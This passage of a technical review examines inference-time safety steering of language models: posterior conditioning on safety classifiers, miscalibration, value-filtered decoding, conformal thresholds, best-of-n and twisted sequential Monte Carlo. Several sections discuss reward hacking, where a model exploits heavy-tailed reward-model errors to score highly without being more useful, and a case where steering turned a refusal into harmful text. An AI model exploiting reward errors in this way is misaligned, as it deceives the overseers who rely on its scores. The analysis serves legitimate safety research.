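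The paper describes the divergence as exponential, but when the good answers earn equal rewards, the odds between them grow more and more slowly, because the advantage shrinks towards zero as the bad answers disappear. The paper also attributes the divergence to the objective, but the update rule determines which mixture of equally good answers training reaches. A rule that changed each number by its advantage alone, without the factor p_i, would preserve the odds. This explains how Shenfeld and colleagues could prove that, under their conditions, RL without a KL term preserves the prior's odds.

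In one experiment, a grid had two equally rewarded destinations, with 35 paths leading to one and 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early on but ended up choosing the destination with 35 paths almost every time. A target distribution that gave every successful path the same probability would assign that destination 83%, so the path counts alone do not explain the result.

The proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's frequency in the sampled group. At the stable point, each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On three reasoning tasks where the valid answers are known, samples from the GRPO-trained models covered 16%, 32% and 10% of those answers. With the correction, they covered 44%, 90% and 61%. Both versions used a KL penalty.

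The correction works only when outcomes repeat within a group. If all the sampled texts are different, it multiplies every reward by the same constant and has no effect, so a developer must first sort texts into kinds. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) extends the idea to continuous outcomes. Reward-proportional sampling also leaves out the prior, which is a problem for safety. With p(safe | x) as the reward and no KL penalty, the cleaner example would end with 39% refusals and 0.8% harmful answers, compared with 13% and 0.3% under the posterior.

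*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) attributes GRPO's collapse to reverse KL. But in the paper's derivation, without an entropy bonus, the target shrinks to the single highest-reward output, and forward KL to that target would have the same solution. The paper's method, DMPO, gives each response in a group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the reward and α controls the spread. It then penalises the squared difference between these target shares and the model's own. DMPO therefore changes the target as well as how the model fits it.

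DMPO raised solution quality on text-based optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference solver's. On visual versions, the matching term alone scored 38.5% and GRPO scored 38.4%, while the combination reached 43.1%. These gains are not direct evidence of greater variety, because the scores measure solution quality and Li and colleagues report lower entropy for DMPO than for GRPO. Distribution matching can also lose modes. In some *MaD-RL* (2026) runs, a category included in the target fell to less than 2% of outputs, even after supervised training had introduced it.

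### When low diversity helps

Concentration improves safety when the lost outputs are harmful. In the cleaner example, the harmful answer has a probability of 0.26% under the soft posterior, so someone who samples 1,000 answers has a 93% chance of seeing it at least once. Raising the safety probabilities to the power 20 practically eliminates that chance, but also leads to more refusals.

Adding variety can work against safety training. Chen and colleagues found that about half of GRPO's groups of eight responses to harmful prompts were entirely unsafe. Every response in such a group gets the same reward, so the safety signal is zero and only the KL penalty and any entropy bonus affect training. If the two have equal weight, training moves the model towards the square root of the prior's probabilities, which turns odds of 9 to 1 between two unsafe answers into 3 to 1. In their experiments,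 unsafe answers to difficult prompts remained frequent and became more varied.

Losing safe answers is usually a drawback. Users get refusals or near-identical replies, and repeated samples no longer show how uncertain the model is. If the one remaining style of answer contains a mistake, every user gets that mistake.

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, limit this cost by blocking only tokens that would lower the value of the prefix below a threshold c. The remaining tokens keep the prior's odds. If a fraction P of the unsteered answers to a prompt is safe, the filter disturbs at most this share of them:

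c / (1 − c) × (1 − P) / P

With P = 0.95 and c = 0.2, the limit is 1.3%. The proof assumes exact values, so when the values are learned estimates, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold using a held-out set of safe answers.

Such a filter still does not sample from the posterior. If tokens A and B have values of 0.9 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.2 changes nothing, while a threshold of 0.5 removes B and a quarter of all safe answers with it.

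Developers can also treat harmful and harmless prompts differently during training. Chen and colleagues apply the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, where the original variety is worth keeping, and add examples of safe responses to harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B refused 0.4% of harmless prompts after training with their full method, compared with 25.6% after GRPO. Their method led to fewer harmful responses than GRPO on WildJailbreak (3.1% versus 12.4%) but slightly more on HarmBench (20.9% versus 18.8%).

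## Errors in the safety likelihood

Even a perfect sampler reproduces the classifier's mistakes. The harm depends on which outputs the classifier misjudges, because conditioning makes some outputs much more common.

Let s(x) be the true probability that output x is safe, and c(x) the classifier's estimate. Only the ratios between the classifier's scores affect the posterior. If c(x) = s(x)/2 for every x, the classifier is badly miscalibrated, but the posterior is still correct because the factor of one half cancels in normalization.

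### A good ranking on the wrong scale

Other kinds of miscalibration do not cancel, even if the classifier ranks every pair of outputs correctly. Einbinder and colleagues trained small networks, called probes, to predict from a language model's internal activations whether the finished response would be safe. Given one safe and one unsafe response, the probes scored the safe one higher about 94% to 96% of the time, but their predicted probabilities were off by 13 to 20 percentage points on average.

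One likely cause is the training loss, which gave unsafe examples a weight of 0.7 and safe ones 0.3. With an ordinary log loss, these weights alone would turn a true probability of 86% into 72%. They would also turn the earlier values of 0.9 for token A and 0.3 for token B into 0.79 and 0.16. A still ranks above B, but a sampler that conditions on the new values picks A 84% of the time instead of 75%.

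Ranking metrics cannot detect errors in the scale of the scores. A developer can correct the scale by grouping labelled outputs with similar scores and replacing each score with the fraction of its group labelled safe.

### What a calibrated classifier leaves behind

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives 90% of a model's outputs a safety score of 0.99 and the other 10% a score of 0.5. Before steering, 94.1% of outputs are safe. Conditioning raises this only to 96.4%, because outputs with a score of 0.5 keep about half their probability, and half of them are unsafe.

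In general, conditioning gives output x the probability p(x)c(x)/E[c], where E is the average over the prior. If the classifier is calibrated for the prompt, a share c of the outputs with score c is safe, so

safe share after conditioning = E[c²] / E[c] = E[c] + Var(c) / E[c]

The improvement from conditioning equals the variance of the scores divided by their mean. A classifier that gives every output a score of 0.941 is also calibrated here, but conditioning on its scores changes nothing because they have no variance. The same formula accounts for the 12.9% of unsafe responses that remained in the household cleaner example.

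Raising the likelihood to a power γ changes the safe share to E[c^(γ+1)] / E[c^γ]. In the example, the safe share is 98.3% at γ = 3, and no power raises it above 99%, the highest score. The last 1% is unsafe outputs with the same score as safe ones, so removing them requires a better classifier or inspecting each output.

### Errors on rare outputs

Suppose that on a hostile prompt, one in 1,000 of the model's answers is safe, and one in 10,000 is a harmful answer that the classifier scores as certainly safe. If the classifier is right about every other answer, its accuracy on unsteered outputs is 99.99%, but after conditioning, one output in 11 is harmful. On a prompt with 99% safe answers, an equally frequent mistake would make only about one steered output in 10,000 harmful.

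A small β can amplify errors even more. Suppose all outputs have the same true reward, but the reward assigned to one output, with a prior probability of one in a million, is too high by 1. That output's share of the tilted distribution is 2% at β = 0.1 and 99.8% at β = 0.05. The reward's average error under the prior is one millionth in both cases.

### When small errors stay small

The theory of inverse problems gives conditions that limit such amplification. A Bayesian problem is well-posed if its posterior exists, is unique and changes only a little when the data change a little. Stuart (2010), in *Inverse problems*, gave assumptions that guarantee this, measuring the change in the posterior by the Hellinger distance, which is small exactly when the total variation distance is small. *Bayesian inverse problems are usually well posed* later simplified and generalised the concept.

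The same theory covers errors in the likelihood. Sprungk (2019), in *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems*, proves a bound that, in the notation used here, reads

TV(correct posterior, actual posterior) ≤ E| log s(x) − log c(x) | / P(safe)

The bound requires that neither likelihood exceeds 1, that the true likelihood reaches 1 for the best outputs, and that both logarithms have finite averages under the prior. In the household cleaner example, suppose the classifier gives the borderline answer a likelihood of 0.8 instead of 0.6. The log error is 0.29 on 30% of outputs, so it averages 0.086, and dividing by 0.757 gives a bound of 0.114. The actual shift is 0.056.

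If some outputs are certainly unsafe, log s(x) is minus infinity and this bound is uninformative. Similar steps without the logarithm give a bound that still works, which is the average of |s(x) − c(x)| divided by the larger of P(safe) and the classifier's average score. On the hostile prompt this is 0.0001/0.0011, or 9.1%, which is exactly the share of harmful outputs.

Both bounds grow as safe outputs become rarer. Sprungk shows that this is a real effect, since a likelihood can be arbitrarily close to the true one on average but peak at a different point. As the data become more informative, the two posteriors concentrate on different points and the distance between them approaches its maximum of 1. Raising a safety likelihood to a high power can have the same effect.

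Some earlier results, known as "Bayesian brittleness", seem to contradict the theory by showing that arbitrarily small changes to a likelihood model can produce almost any conclusion the prior allows, however much data there is. Sprungk explains that stability depends largely on how one measures the size of a change. It holds for changes that are small in the average log-likelihood, so a safety team needs to estimate error in that measure.

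### Rewards without an upper limit

Sprungk's theorem excludes unbounded likelihoods. Unlike a classifier's probability, which never exceeds 1, a reward model's raw score may have no upper limit. According to *Well-posedness of Bayesian inverse problems in quasi-Banach spaces with stable priors* (2017), the log-likelihood must also grow more slowly if extreme values are common under the prior than if the prior is Gaussian.

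In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model reward as a response's true usefulness plus an error. They call the error heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential decay. They prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the original model, while being no more useful.

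Suppose, for example, that the unsteered model's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t² for any t above 1, so its average reward is 2. If training raises the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100 and changes nothing else, the average rises to about 22, and the KL divergence from the unsteered model is 0.08. If training instead raises the chance of a reward above a million to one in 100,000, the average is again about 22, but the divergence is only 0.00015. In this second case, at most one response in 100,000 has changed, so a typical user would notice no improvement.

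A heavy-tailed reward also makes the average of exp(r/β) infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution that the sampler is meant to target does not exist.

Conditioning on a high reward has a related problem. Suppose the reward is the sum of usefulness and an independent error, usefulness follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is 20. If the error is also standard normal, the expected usefulness is 10, half of the reward. If the error instead follows a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails, the expected usefulness is only about 0.1, because a reward that high is much more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely useful response. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, conditioning on ever higher rewards eventually brings no gain in usefulness. If the error is independent and its tails are light enough,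 and usefulness has no upper limit, the gain is unlimited.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's rewards were approximately normal. Its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also ran an adversarial search for high-reward strings. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in average reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35. The exploit in the proof therefore did not work on this reward model, at least not with the strings the search found.

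The theorems also have limits. The harmful solutions are among many that score well, so training may not find them. The guarantees for light-tailed errors assume that error and usefulness are independent, which Kwa and colleagues doubt holds in practice.

Limiting the reward of each response prevents this failure, but limiting only the average reward does not, because the model can still reach that limit with a few extreme responses and otherwise stay close to the original model. Using log c(x) as the reward automatically sets an upper limit of zero on each response, although rare misclassified outputs can still do damage on hostile prompts.

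### Value-filtered decoding

A steering method can also reduce the effect of errors by using less of the likelihood's detail. Einbinder and colleagues' value-filtered decoding uses only whether a token's value is below a threshold τ, and blocks the token if it is. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the prior of any next-token distribution that excludes the blocked tokens. To sample from it, the program draws a token, estimates its value with a probe and accepts it if the value is at least τ. Otherwise it draws 39 more candidates and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest value if none does.

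With exact values, the filter would make every output safe if P(safe) is at least τ. A finished text has a value of 1 or 0, and every prefix that passes has at least one continuation that also passes. The unsafe outputs in the experiments must therefore come from errors in the estimated values or from steps where no candidate passed.

The earlier limit on the share of safe texts that the filter disturbs, τ/(1 − τ) × (1 − P)/P for a prompt with a fraction P of safe answers, comes from following the ratio

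S = P(prefix | text ends unsafe) / P(prefix | text ends safe)

as the text grows. S starts at 1, and its average over safe texts stays at 1, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Ville's inequality says that the chance of such a quantity ever reaching a level L is at most 1/L. By Bayes' rule, the value falls below τ exactly when S exceeds (1 − τ)/τ × P/(1 − P), and the reciprocal of this level is the bound. At τ = 0.5, it is 19% for a prompt with P = 0.84, but 100% for one with P = 0.5, where it guarantees nothing.

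Einbinder and colleagues choose τ for estimated values with conformal risk control, a statistical method that sets a threshold from labelled examples. They record the lowest estimated value in each of several hundred safe responses and choose τ so that only a target share of these minima falls below it. The expected rate of needless interventions on new responses from the same source is then at most the target, even if the probe returns random numbers. The guarantee limits interventions on safe responses but does not cover unsafe ones.

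### When a threshold is more robust

The usual alternative is the token rule, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV). If every value estimate is within η of the truth, the total variation distance between the intended and actual next-token distributions is at most

tanh(λη/2)

For λ = 10 and η = 0.1, the largest possible shift in probability is 0.46. This happens when a group of tokens should have a probability of 27%, but the probe overestimates their values by 0.1 and underestimates all the others by 0.1. The group's probability then becomes 73%. At λ = 1, the largest possible shift is 0.05.

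The filter's distribution can change only if some token's value lies within η of τ, but then it can change more than the token rule's. Suppose τ = 0.5, one token has a value of 0.45 and a prior probability of 90%, and another has a value of 0.8 and a prior probability of 10%. The exact filter always picks the second token. If the probe overestimates the first token's value by 0.1, the filter picks the first token 90% of the time.

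A simulation by Einbinder and colleagues shows the same dependence. It used 50 tokens, a threshold of 0.55 and an error of 0.05 that always pushed values towards the threshold. The filter picked a token below the threshold 3% of the time when the values clustered around 0.2 and 0.8, but 58% of the time when they clustered around 0.4, because many tokens then fell just short of the threshold.

In both cases, the filter's tokens still had a higher average value than those from exponential weighting, by 0.24 and 0.04. But this comparison favours the filter, because it requires every token to reach the threshold, while exponential weighting only requires the average to reach it.

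### What the filter achieved

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on prompts from several safety datasets. The table shows the share of responses that an AI judge labelled safe at different targets for needless interventions, and how often the program fell back on the best of 40 failing candidates. The safety figures have standard errors of one to three percentage points.

| Target | Safe, HH-RLHF | Safe, BeaverTails | Fallback, HH-RLHF |
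|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 84% | 86% | – |
| 5% | 83.0% | 86.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 89.5% | 85.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 93.5% | 90.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 96.0% | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 96.0% | 95.0% | 68.0% |

The filter made no measurable difference to safety when its target allowed it to disturb 5% of safe responses. The large gains came at targets of about half or more. Its outputs were still more similar to the unsteered model's than those of three rival methods, including the token rule, and about as helpful at the same level of safety.

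Einbinder and colleagues tested robustness by adding random noise to the value estimates. The filter gave safer outputs than the token rule in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, however, the filter's share of safe outputs fell from 93.5% without noise to 87.5% with the most noise, while the token rule's share was 79.5% in both cases. The token rule ran at λ = 0.2, where it steers weakly, so errors in the value estimates can change its outputs only slightly. The tests therefore don't show that the filter was less sensitive to noise than a token rule of equal strength.

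Some interventions made the response less safe. In one example, the unsteered model declined to explain how to make a petrol bomb, but the filter blocked a token in the refusal and the new continuation began to describe one. The judge is another source of error. It disagreed with the researchers on 8.6% of a balanced sample of 280 responses. The same judge supplied both the probe's training labels and the final safety scores, so the results would not show any harm that it consistently misses.

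### Setting the threshold from observed errors

A guarantee on unsafe outputs requires both labelled errors and labelled successes. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) uses such labels to control false claims. The conference version is titled *Conformal Steering of LLMs via Posterior Sampling*.

The method scores each claim in a response from 0 to 1, assuming the earlier claims are correct, and multiplies the scores. The posterior keeps responses whose product reaches a threshold τ. If the scores were perfectly calibrated at every step, at most 10% of the responses kept at a threshold of 0.9 would contain a false claim. Real scores are not perfectly calibrated, so the method uses labelled responses to choose τ.

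Some prompts may have no response that passes, which would leave the posterior undefined. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add an abstention, such as "I don't know", to the prior with a probability of 10% and count it as always correct. Suppose the language model draws 20 responses to a prompt, eight pass and two of those contain a false claim. The error rate for that prompt is

0.9 × 2/20 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 8/20) = 0.196

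and the sampler abstains 22% of the time. A stricter threshold can temporarily raise this rate by removing correct responses first, so the method uses the highest rate at the current threshold or any stricter one. It averages these rates over all calibration prompts, adds a small correction and picks the lowest τ that meets the target.

The resulting guarantee holds for any scorer, provided that new prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. When the model has drawn finitely many responses, the guarantee covers sampling from those responses, and it extends to the full posterior as their number grows.

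Emmenegger and colleagues tested the method on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On biographies, the error rate stayed within the target at every level. In the mathematics tests, an earlier method that deletes doubtful claims after generation left many solutions incomplete once the target for correct responses reached 60%. With posterior sampling, the solutions that the model did give were complete more often as the target rose.

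Abstentions account for part of this success. A sampler that abstains 80% of the time and makes an error in half of its remaining answers meets a 10% error target. In the biography test, the answers the model gave were slightly less likely to be entirely correct than those from the deletion method. An AI judge also preferred the deletion method's biographies once it counted abstentions. In safety steering, abstaining means refusing, so a developer would need to report the refusal rate alongside the guaranteed error rate.

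The guarantee also holds only on average over prompts. Ye, Pan and Li, in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, point out that a single threshold can give hard prompts too little protection and easy ones too much. They instead learn a threshold that depends on features of the prompt.

### Combining imperfect reward models

Another remedy is to give an unreliable reward less weight. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several language models and reward models into one target:

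target(x) ∝ p_1(x)^(w_1) × p_2(x)^(w_2) × … × p_m(x)^(w_m)

A reward model enters the product as exp(r). The method draws candidate responses from the first model, scores them with all the others, and adjusts the weights using a small set of questions with known answers. It extends HedgeTune, a 2025 method that tunes only the strength of a single reward. HedgeTune comes from one of several recent studies of reward errors in methods such as best-of-n.

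In one experiment, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino paired an image-and-text model with artificial reward models of known accuracy and adjusted the weights on 200 science questions. The image-and-text model alone answered 63.4% of questions correctly. Relying entirely on a poor reward model lowered accuracy to that of the reward model. With adjusted weights, accuracy returned to roughly the image-and-text model's own level as the reward model became unreliable. When the reward model was wrong more often than random guessing, the best weight was negative.

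They also combined four small language models on grade-school mathematics. When Qwen2-1.5B generated the candidates, the adjusted weights raised accuracy from 44.1% to 64.2%, compared with 56.0% for equal weights and 63.2% for the best version of best-of-n. When Phi-3.5, the strongest model, generated them, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 83.9%, slightly below the 84.5% of best-of-n. The adjusted weights were clearly better than equal weights for the weaker models, but only slightly better than a well-chosen version of best-of-n.

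Adding reward models helps less if they make the same mistakes. In the paper's Gaussian model of expert errors, if each expert is right 84% of the time, ten experts with independent errors are together right 99.9% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy falls to 91%, and adding more experts cannot raise it above about 92%. Reward models trained on similar human judgements may well have correlated errors. The paper's experiments did not include safety tasks, for which people would first have to supply the correct labels.

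### Ordinary outputs and steered ones

All of these remedies learn from labelled outputs, most of which come from an unsteered model. Exact conditioning preserves calibration for a single prompt, because the probabilities of outputs with the same score change by the same factor, but it may not preserve calibration across prompts.

Suppose half of all prompts are ordinary and half hostile, and the classifier gives every output a score of 0.9 or 0. Every output that scores 0 is unsafe. On ordinary prompts, 90% of outputs score 0.9, and 99% of those are safe. On hostile prompts, only 10% score 0.9, and 9% of those are safe. Most outputs that score 0.9 come from ordinary prompts, so 90% of all outputs with that score are safe and the classifier is perfectly calibrated. Steering then ensures that every output scores 0.9. Half of the outputs with that score now come from hostile prompts, so only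 54% of all outputs with that score are safe.

A labelled set can also be too small to include rare harmful outputs. A harmful output that appears once in 10,000 draws has a 90% chance of being absent from a set of 1,000, whether the set is used to calibrate a classifier, a threshold or a group of reward models. Methods that search for high scores, such as further training, may also favour particular outputs among those with equal scores, which can make the calibration invalid even for a single prompt.

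Much of the theory has the same limitation. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, note that existing analyses usually take the reward's error as given, for example as its average squared error over the unsteered model's outputs. Such an average can be low despite an error like the inflated reward on the one-in-a-million output.

Hanneke and colleagues instead ask when a yes-or-no reward can be learned from labelled responses. They prove that this depends on whether the class of possible rewards has a finite "alignment dimension". This is the largest number of response pairs for which, whichever response in each pair is chosen as the good one, some reward in the class matches all the choices. Their learner runs a tournament of pairwise comparisons between candidate responses. If at least 10% of the unsteered responses to each prompt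 are good, 47 candidates include a good one with at least 99% probability. But the result assumes that test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts and that the unsteered model generates the candidates, so it does not cover attackers who choose prompts to defeat the classifier.

A developer can label steered outputs directly, but every new threshold or classifier changes the distribution of those outputs and requires new labels. Emmenegger and colleagues consider this too much labeling, so they reweight unsteered responses instead. With 20 responses per prompt, however, reweighting provides little information about outputs that are rare before steering and common afterwards.

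## Correcting the sampler with weights, resampling and backtracking

Running point-estimate guidance for longer does not remove its bias. A developer with spare computing time can instead draw many candidates and weight them, or repeatedly lengthen and shorten a single candidate. Most of these methods approach the posterior as computation grows, but best-of-n, probably the most popular, does not.

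### Importance weighting

Importance weighting draws K outputs from a distribution q that is easy to sample, called the proposal, and gives each output the weight

w(x) = p(x) · p(safe | x) / q(x)

It then returns one of the K outputs, with probability proportional to its weight. Dividing by q(x) compensates for outputs that the proposal produces too often. If the proposal is the unsteered model, p and q cancel, and the weight is the classifier's score.

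In the household cleaner example, importance weighting with the unsteered model as the proposal returns the harmful answer 1.4% of the time with K = 2 draws and about 0.30% of the time with K = 10, close to the posterior's 0.26%. Unlike rejection sampling, it always stops after K draws, but it returns an unsafe answer if all K draws are unsafe.

The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of P(safe), which becomes useful for measuring how good a sampler is.

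### What best-of-n samples

Best-of-n draws n outputs from the unsteered model and returns the one with the highest score. In the cleaner example, this gives the following probabilities.

| Method | Helpful | Refusal | Borderline | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft posterior | 63% | 13% | 24% | 0.3% |
| Best of 4 | 63% | 34% | 3% | 0.01% |
| Best of 16 | 19% | 81% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
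| Best of 64 | 0.1% | 99.9% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

More draws bring importance weighting closer to the posterior, but they take best-of-n towards pure maximisation, which here means refusing every time.

Best-of-n does have an exact Bayesian description. Let F(x) be the fraction of unsteered outputs that score lower than x, and suppose ties are negligible. Output x wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, so its probability is

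n · p(x) · F(x)^(n−1)

The best-of-n distribution is the posterior given the event "x outscores n − 1 fresh draws". It is also a tilted distribution, with log F(x) as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Best-of-n therefore conditions on an output's rank among the model's own outputs, so it picks an output with a safety score of 1.00 over one with 0.95 just as surely as over one with 0.02.

The advantage of ranking is that no output can become more than n times as likely as before, whereas the usual tilted distribution can multiply an output's probability by as much as exp(reward range/β). The KL divergence of the ranked distribution from the unsteered model is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 3.6 nats at n = 100.

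If the safety label is yes-or-no and ties are broken at random, the returned output is an exact sample from the hard posterior whenever at least one of the n outputs is safe.

### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much true quality best-of-n loses when the reward model makes mistakes. Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error on unsteered outputs. They compare best-of-n with any reference distribution π* that earns a high true reward, and measure coverage by

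C = average of π*(x)/p(x) over outputs x drawn from π*

If π* is the unsteered model restricted to its best tenth of outputs, C is 10. Leaving out logarithms and constants, best-of-n falls short of π* by at most

C/n + ε√n

As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output, but the second term grows because the batch is also more likely to contain an output that the model scores far too high.

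Their lower bound shows that the loss in the second term can actually occur. For any ε up to 1/4 and any n above a constant, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-n loses about ε√n. For example, suppose ordinary answers are worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly, but one answer in 2,500 is worth nothing and scores slightly above 0.5. The reward model's root-mean-square error is only 0.01. Best-of-100 returns the worthless answer 4% of the time and loses 0.02 on average, while best-of-2,500 returns it 63% of the time and loses 0.32.

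Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed loss of best-of-n is of order ε^(2/3), while the best possible algorithm achieves order ε√C. At ε = 0.001 and moderate coverage, these losses are roughly 0.01 and 0.001. Best-of-n matches the better rate only if the ratio π*(x)/p(x) is small for every output, not just on average.

The alternative that Huang and colleagues propose, inference-time pessimism, has a different target:

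p(x) · max(0, (r(x) − λ)/β)

The cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to one. This target is the optimum of the usual training objective when the KL divergence is replaced by a chi-squared divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. The weight grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, so a single overrated output gains less. In the cleaner example, with r = p(safe | x) and β = 0.5, the target contains 67% helpful answers, 14% refusals, 19% borderline answers and no harmful ones.

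To sample from it, the program draws n outputs, uses them to estimate λ, then applies rejection sampling. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this takes on the order of 10 draws, compared with about 22,000 for the exponential weight. The guarantee matches the best possible rate when β is about ε/√C, and it still holds as n grows. Developers usually do not know ε or C, so they have to tune β by experiment.

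The tests used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 draws per question. The table shows the percentage gain in accuracy over the unsteered model on grade-school problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH).

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
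| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ARMO-RM, 7B | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

Pessimism and best-of-n differ clearly only with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n made the model worse. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error, and the comparison used the best β for pessimism but did not tune n for best-of-n. Huang and colleagues suspect that correct-or-incorrect tasks favour best-of-n, since the average and worst-case ratios are equal on such tasks.

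### Two replies from 2026

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to judging methods by the size of a "true reward", which may mean little because people train reward models on comparisons. They instead measure the win rate, which is how often a response beats one from the unsteered model, and define the reward model's error as how often it picks the wrong winner between two unsteered responses. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and the pessimistic method can be arbitrarily worse than the best alternative.

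This defence is weakest for safety. In a win rate, a slightly clumsy answer and a catastrophic one each count as one loss. Sriraman and Block explain that best-of-n looks better under their measure because rare outputs with extreme rewards barely affect the measure. Safety teams worry most about those outputs.

They agree that a large n still leads to reward hacking, and they offer a simple repair, which is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top 1/M. As N grows, this approaches the unsteered model conditioned on scoring in its own top 1/M, so no response becomes more than M times as likely as under the unsteered model. With M = 2, the cleaner example settles at 80% helpful answers and 20% refusals, whereas best-of-n would eventually always refuse. In the example with one overrated answer in 2,500, best-of-1,000 returns that answer 33% of the time, while choosing at random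 from the top tenth of the same 1,000 returns it about 0.4% of the time.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, argue that the right amount of caution depends on the prompt. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and weight each candidate by

[1 + (α − 1) r/λ]^(1/(α−1))

Here λ sets the steering strength. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight, and at α = 2 it is linear. With λ = 0.1, a candidate with reward 1 gets about 22,000 times the weight of a candidate with reward 0 as α approaches 1, 36 times at α = 1.5, and 11 times at α = 2.

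In their analysis, caution works better when many candidates score close to the maximum, and boldness when few do. They call the first case "heavy-tailed", which differs from Kwa and colleagues' use of the term for errors. The program estimates which case applies from the top √N scores and sets α accordingly. With up to 1,024 candidates on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tasks, the adaptive rule reached higher true rewards than pessimism and avoided the late decline of best-of-n. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimate is noisy below about 50 candidates.

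I would not carry this rule over to safety scores without testing it.

In Hsu and colleagues' fitted model, prompts with few high-scoring answers get a more aggressive setting than prompts with many. Hostile prompts often have few high-scoring answers, and they are also where a misclassified output does the most damage.

### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Best-of-n and importance weighting judge only finished texts, so they spend most of their computation on texts that went wrong early. Sequential Monte Carlo weights the texts as they grow. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, adapt it to language models with a learned estimate ψ of the look-ahead term, which statisticians call a twist function. The program keeps K partial texts, called particles, and repeats three steps:

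1. Extend every particle by one token drawn from a proposal q.
2. Give every particle the weight [p(token | prefix) / q(token | prefix)] × ψ(new prefix) / ψ(old prefix).
3. Draw K particles from the current set, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to the weights.

The third step, resampling, copies promising particles and drops poor ones. At the last token, the actual likelihood of the finished text replaces ψ(new prefix).

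Suppose the program has eight particles. Four begin with token A, which has a value of 0.9, and four begin with token B, which has a value of 0.3. With exact estimates and the unsteered model as the proposal, the weights are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for A and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for B. After resampling, an average of six particles begin with A and two with B, which matches the posterior probabilities of 75% and 25%.

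If we multiply a text's weights together, every intermediate ψ cancels, and only the true likelihood remains. Wrong estimates therefore waste particles but don't change the limit as K grows. Even the exponential token rule could serve as ψ, because the later weights would remove its bias.

Zhao and colleagues reduce the waste with a better proposal distribution. They multiply the model's token probabilities by ψ and rescale, which makes particles more likely to contain promising text before any weighting. They train ψ by raising it on prefixes of texts drawn from the target distribution and lowering it on prefixes that the current ψ overweights. This minimises a forward KL divergence at each length, which penalises giving too little weight to prefixes that could still end well.

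Resampling also makes the particles less diverse. Even with equal weights, drawing K particles with replacement keeps only about 63% of the originals when K is large. The copies diverge as they grow, but they share a beginning. With 16 particles and resampling at every token, all 16 typically descend from a single particle about 30 tokens earlier. A 200-token run would then yield 16 texts that share roughly their first 170 tokens. Programs often slow this loss of diversity by resampling only when the weights become very uneven. A developer who wants several independent answers should still run the whole procedure several times and keep one text from each run.

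In one test, a 33-million-parameter story model had to produce stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Filtering could take hundreds of thousands of draws per story, and importance weighting with the unsteered model generally found no such story. Resampling with the learned ψ succeeded with enough particles. Including ψ in the proposal reduced the number of particles needed by orders of magnitude, and resampling then made little difference. Toxic stories are a convenient test because they are rare, and the same calculation applies to rare safe answers.

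### Bounds from both sides

The distance between a sampler and its target usually depends on an unknown constant, the total weight Z, which for a safety posterior is P(safe). Zhao and colleagues bound log Z from below and above.

For the lower bound, the program runs the sampler and takes the logarithm of its estimate of Z. The estimate is correct on average, so by Jensen's inequality its logarithm is too low on average. For the upper bound, the program places one exact sample from the target among the particles and keeps it through every resampling step. This raises the estimate enough that its logarithm is too high on average. The gap between the two bounds is at least the sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the target and the distribution of texts that the sampler returns.

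In the cleaner example, log Z is −0.278. Importance weighting with the unsteered model gives these bounds:

| K | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.570 | −0.164 | 0.406 |
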